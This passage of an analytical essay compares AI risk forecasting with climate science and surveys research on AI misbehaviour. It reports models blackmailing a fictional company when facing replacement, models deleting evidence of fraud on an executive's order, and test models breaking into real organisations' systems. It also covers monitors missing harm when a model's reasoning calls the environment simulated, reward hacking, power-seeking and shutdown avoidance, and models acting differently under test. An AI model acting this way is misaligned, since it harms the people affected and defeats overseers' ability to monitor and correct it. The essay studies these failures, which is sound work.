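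Why the rate changed is less clear. AI may have begun to speed up the research that improves AI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. The two explanations lead to different predictions, as rival accounts of the cool Pacific did during the warming slowdown. The fall in loss should slow when the backlog runs out if gw is right, but it should stay fast or get faster if AI is driving it.

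The loss data break from their earlier trend in 2026, but ECI and another capability index do not. METR's tentative explanation for the gap is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, in three of the four measures it examined.

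Climate scientists disagree about how to process thermometer readings, but they agree that the global average temperature is the quantity to predict. AI forecasters have no agreed quantity to predict, so someone whose forecast fails on one measure can often find another on which it succeeded. A fair test therefore requires naming the measure beforehand.

### From capability to catastrophe

Suppose Ann and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that AI will surpass human researchers by 2030. Ann thinks such an AI would have an 80% chance of causing human extinction, and Ben thinks 1%. Ann therefore puts the risk of extinction from such an AI arriving by 2030 at 40%, and Ben at 0.5%. If it does arrive by then, Ann's figure rises to 80% and Ben's to 1%. Both are right to be more worried, but they made the same prediction about capabilities, so its success doesn't show whose estimate of the danger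 is better. It counts only against the view that AI is safe because it will remain weak.

Evidence for one claim about AI capabilities may only partly support the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments, for example, might prevent that. METR's measurements of speed do not address whether a superintelligence would kill people.

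Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record of forecasting AI capabilities should make someone more credible about catastrophe. They imagine someone who has called many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe it, because predicting elections takes no knowledge of aliens. Capability and catastrophe are more closely related than that, since understanding how AI systems work would help in forecasting both. But people can predict capabilities well without that understanding, by extending a trend line, and someone who extended METR's curve correctly has not shown any insight into what goals an AI would have.

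## Whether agreement and mechanism support claims about AI

Climate models describe the planet, so when they agree, several descriptions of the same thing agree. Language models are examples of AI, not descriptions of it. If sixteen of them misbehave in the same way, researchers have observed that behavior in sixteen cases, as if astronomers had found a greenhouse effect on sixteen planets. An ensemble of climate models is more like a collection of forecasts and theories about AI, and whether those agree for good reasons is a separate question.

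### Sixteen models in a fictional office

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study released by Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models from several developers the same job at a fictional company. Each model could read the company's email and act without asking anyone. In some versions, the emails showed that the company was about to replace the model, or that the company's goals now conflicted with the model's instructions. In one scenario, leading models from five developers resorted to blackmail in 79 to 96% of runs.

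A mistake in one company's training can't explain a result that appears in models from five companies. But the scenario might explain it, because every model faced the same one, and Lynch and colleagues had deliberately left few harmless ways to succeed. On Schupbach's account of agreement, testing a seventeenth model in the same office would add little support compared with testing models in a different office.

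*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested a different story ten times on each of 16 models. The model's instructions were to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The executive then asked it to delete the messages of an employee who had found evidence of fraud and been hurt. The models complied in 105 of 160 runs, but seven models complied every time and four never did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deleted the messages in all ten runs, while its later GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten. A model that complied a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of never complying in ten runs, but the contrast between models is too large to be chance. It shows that present training methods do not make this failure inevitable.

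The two studies also concern nearly opposite faults, since the blackmailing models acted against their company and the deleting models obeyed theirs too readily. The finding that many models do serious harm in some fictional office scenario is robust, but the studies do not support a single explanation of why they do it.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the blackmail as evidence that AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail is a distinctly human behaviour, so the evidence fits human drives better. If both theories make blackmail about equally likely, the Bayes factor between them is about 1, and repeating the experiment on more models would not change that.

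### Four developers and one faulty test

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI each confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. These four findings are not fully independent, because each company had a case that arose at Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems for developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers had picked a fictional company name that matched a real internet domain, and that the test environment had internet access. The vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation, but a handful did not. OpenAI describes the same coincidence of names in its case. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) traces Meta's case to Irregular.

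The shared test is a common source of error, like the faulty forcings that all the CMIP5 centres used after 2005. Irregular's mistake does not explain every case, though, because two arose elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at its own tests (quoted in Willison 2026). The Record notes that the institute had allowed the models internet access. OpenAI's models had earlier broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes that case from the configuration errors, because the AI found its own way onto the internet.

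The incidents still don't show how often models behave this way, because they were discovered only when something went wrong. Anthropic found its first three incidents, comprising six runs, in a search of about 141,000 transcripts. Dividing either count by 141,000 would give a misleading rate, since few of the runs searched are likely to have put the model in a comparable position.

The developers also disagree about what they found. Google said that its model Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google does not count this as misalignment, meaning an AI acting against its developers' intentions. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, quotes a Google executive as saying that "the model acted appropriately". Anthropic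 at first called its incidents closer to operational failures. In September it revised that judgement, because its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that they were on the real internet. The models did behave differently, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went much further than Gemini. But without a shared definition, nobody can count how many developers have found misalignment.

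### How far language models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how independent language models' errors are. They took 71 models' answers to one set of multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where two models were both wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time. We would see that rate if the two shared a mistake in 40% of these cases and guessed separately in the rest, since 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6.

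This somewhat overstates the dependence, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people answering independently would also tend to choose those. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so better models may be less useful for checking one another.

Whether shared training weakens a finding such as Lynch and colleagues' depends on the claim. If the claim is that systems that learn from internet text and then from human approval will, under pressure, blackmail people, shared training is part of the claim, as the physics of greenhouse gases is part of Lloyd's causal core. Shared training is a rival explanation if the claim is about any advanced AI. The models may all have learned from the same stories about scheming computers, and an AI built differently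 might not behave like them.

Shared errors do more direct damage when one AI grades another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Anthropic found a related weakness when it gave records of the Mythos 5 incident to a monitor built on another Claude model. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's written reasoning, which described the environment as simulated, and about half when that reasoning was removed.

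### Agreement among forecasters

The largest survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), had 2,778 respondents. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5%. But answers in the survey depended heavily on the question. Respondents asked when machines would outperform people at every task gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked when machines could take over every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so agreement within either group partly reflects the wording its members read.

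Published forecasts also share data. The AI Futures Project relies so heavily on METR's measurements that the two are closer to one source than two.

Shared assumptions are harder to spot. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many treat AI as a rival to humans and few consider infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. If most of the papers leave out the institutions that might step in, their agreement that people could lose control is weak evidence that those institutions would fail. Bareis and colleagues conclude that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged for plausibility. That conclusion is too strong for conditional claims that specify a date. Their search ended in September 2024, before the experiments on blackmail, and excluded the blogs and books where, by their own account,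 much of the debate takes place.

Forecasters who consult several chatbots gain less than they might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. If n forecasters make errors of equal size with a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

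n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.78, three models are worth about 1.2, and a hundred are worth less than 1.3. Some of this correlation is innocent, however. Two forecasters who both correctly give a 60% chance of rain will miss by the same amount whether or not it rains, though neither has made a mistake.

### Over-optimising an imperfect measure

The best-tested theory of AI misbehaviour is more limited than the physics of greenhouse warming. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. The score is an imperfect measure of what people want. If the chatbot is trained hard enough to raise the score, it will exploit the score's flaws, which researchers call reward hacking.

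Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising while the true score rose and later fell. When they generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the true score followed

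true score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when d = 2 and is back to zero at d = 4. Halving β doubles both the peak and the distance at which it occurs.

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model show similar deterioration. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, published that year, Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed mathematically that more optimisation keeps helping if very large errors in the measure are rare enough and unrelated to true quality. If such errors are common enough, the measured score can rise without limit while the true outcome hardly improves, even when developers penalise the system for straying from its original behaviour.

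This is a real mechanism with an implication that researchers can check on present systems. But it predicts only a shape, so researchers have to measure α and β again for each system. It also predicts worse answers, which is very different from predicting an attempt to take control.

### Whether most goals favour power

The argument connecting misbehaviour to catastrophe is more abstract. Many goals are easier to achieve with more money or computing power, and nearly all are harder for an AI to achieve once it has been switched off. An AI with almost any goal would therefore have a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown.

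Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In an invented example, an AI can accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best satisfies its goal, an AI that plans perfectly will avoid shutdown nine times out of ten.

Critics object to the assumption that all goals are equally likely. Developers do not choose goals at random, and if training makes it 95% likely that the AI prefers to accept shutdown, the chance that it prefers to avoid shutdown falls from 90% to 5%. Critics also object that the theorem applies to perfect planners, whereas trained systems plan imperfectly. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli answered the second objection in 2022 by extending the result to many imperfect decision-makers. In *Instrumental Divergence*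 (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepted random desires for the sake of argument and still found only some of the expected tendencies. These included keeping options open and preserving one's present desires, but he found no general bias towards acquiring resources. Gallow concluded that this supports the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

Conservation of energy holds in the real atmosphere whatever modellers assume, and physicists can measure the quantities it relates. Turner's theorem is mathematically certain, but it applies only to systems that satisfy its premises, and nobody knows how closely a trained AI satisfies them. Climate scientists would be in a similar position if they had the formula ΔT = F/λ but no measurement of F or λ.

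Yudkowsky and Soares propose a different mechanism, by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet humans came to want things such as ice cream, so training may also produce goals its designers never intended. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every number in the network. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the child usually comes to condemn it too.

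*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) has evidence for both sides. In experiments on older Claude models, training directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is a different task. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, which makes it more plausible that stories about scheming AIs do harm. So alignment training can carry over to new situations, but a good score on situations like those used in training does not show that it has, just as matching past warming after tuning does not show that a climate model has the right sensitivity.

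### Looking inside the network

Knutti wanted climate models to be right for the right reasons. To check this for an AI, researchers would have to know how the network produces its behaviour. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies this, moved its main effort away from explaining networks completely. Jack Lindsey wrote in a post on the team's priorities that a complete explanation had proved difficult, and that the team would turn to safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. Translating a network's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

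AI has nearly the opposite difficulty from climate science. Climate scientists know the equations for moving air but cannot solve them finely enough to follow every cloud. AI developers have every number in the network and can run it exactly, but they lack a simpler description that would let them predict what it will do in new situations. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity during the incident and found only weak evidence that what the model wrote differed from its internal state.

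### Rerunning the same event

AI researchers have a great advantage over climate scientists because they can experiment on the system they study. Climate scientists can't rerun June 1991 without the eruption of Pinatubo, but Anthropic could return to a chosen moment in the Mythos 5 incident, change the evidence in front of the model and let it continue. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

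Researchers can also test a mechanism by varying the cause. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and tried it on eight of its released models, none of which carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in settings that encourage reward hacking carried it out in 38% of runs. This result links over-optimisation to serious harm more directly than any theorem does, but it comes from one model in one simulation.

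In another experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more exercises in respecting limits, such as impossible tasks in which only giving up earned a reward. An AI grader scored how far each version argued its way around evidence or rules, from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the midway point, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the copy with the extra exercises. Climate scientists cannot run an equivalent experiment because they have no second Earth. Anthropic still did not find a definitive cause of the fault. Mild forms of it occurred during training but did not become more common over time, so the training did not seem to be rewarding them.

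### Subjects that recognise a test

Measuring a planet's temperature does not change how it warms, but an AI may behave differently when its surroundings look like a test, and researchers cannot assume they know in which direction. In one of Lynch and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs in which it wrote that it was being tested, so a test that looked artificial would have made the model seem safer than it was.

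Anthropic's reconstruction of its own incidents suggests the opposite. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of the runs. In about three-quarters of those, the model treated the whole environment as simulated in its written reasoning, and in the rest it treated the people as bots or actors. A realistic test might therefore have produced less harm. The model was right that the reconstruction was a simulation, but it had written the same thing in the original incident, which was real.

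When buoys replaced ships, oceanographers could correct the temperature record because they knew that ship measurements were too warm. Researchers cannot correct an AI test in the same way if its bias could either raise or lower the result. They also cannot rely on what a model writes about its beliefs. Anthropic relied on this kind of evidence in July, and later said it should have avoided such strong claims.

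### Harms that nobody has listed

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that climate scientists have defined observables, such as sea level and the rate at which species die out, and physical and ecological models for predicting them, while analysts of advanced AI cannot even list the events to which they would attach probabilities. They propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurers, working separately, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorist attacks that have never happened.

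Anthropic's incidents support them on a small scale. Before 2026 the company had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so its pre-release tests did not reveal the problem. Climate science has had surprises too, including the ozone hole, and writing more scenarios would not show whether the list of them was complete. But a climate scientist who overlooks some kind of damage can still project the temperature, while someone who overlooks a way for AI to fail may have nothing else to measure.

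### Each generation is a new object

Climate scientists have always studied the same planet, but AI developers replace their models every few months. In the reconstruction, four Claude models from before Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 21 to 39% of runs. Mythos 5 did so in 82%, which would have surprised anyone extrapolating from the earlier models. The rate fell to 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1.

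Part of the reason was that Anthropic had left some early exercises in respecting limits out of Mythos 5's training because they seemed to make the model lazy. Anthropic now regards this as a mistake. A projection of how the next model will behave must therefore be conditional on its training, as a climate projection is conditional on emissions.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that friendly behaviour in weak systems is little evidence of how powerful ones will behave. They are right in one respect, because a system too weak to seize power will not seize it, whatever its goals, so its failure to do so is not a severe test of those goals. Stainforth and colleagues made a similar objection to projections of climates that nobody has experienced, and the best answer was that greenhouse gases will trap heat by the same physics as before.

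Barnett and colleagues give a similar answer for AI. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI found and fixed problems. This record supports expecting further progress on faults that developers can see. It is weaker evidence about faults that a more capable system could hide, and Anthropic expects that future models may recognise tests and behave better during them. The link between reward hacking and harm is a better candidate for a lasting regularity, because researchers can measure it again in each generation of models. If the link stayed equally strong as systems became much more capable, we could learn more about later systems from present experiments. If it changed unpredictably from one model to the next, Yudkowsky and Soares would be right that we can learn little from these experiments, but others would also be right to doubt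 the pair's confidence about what comes later.
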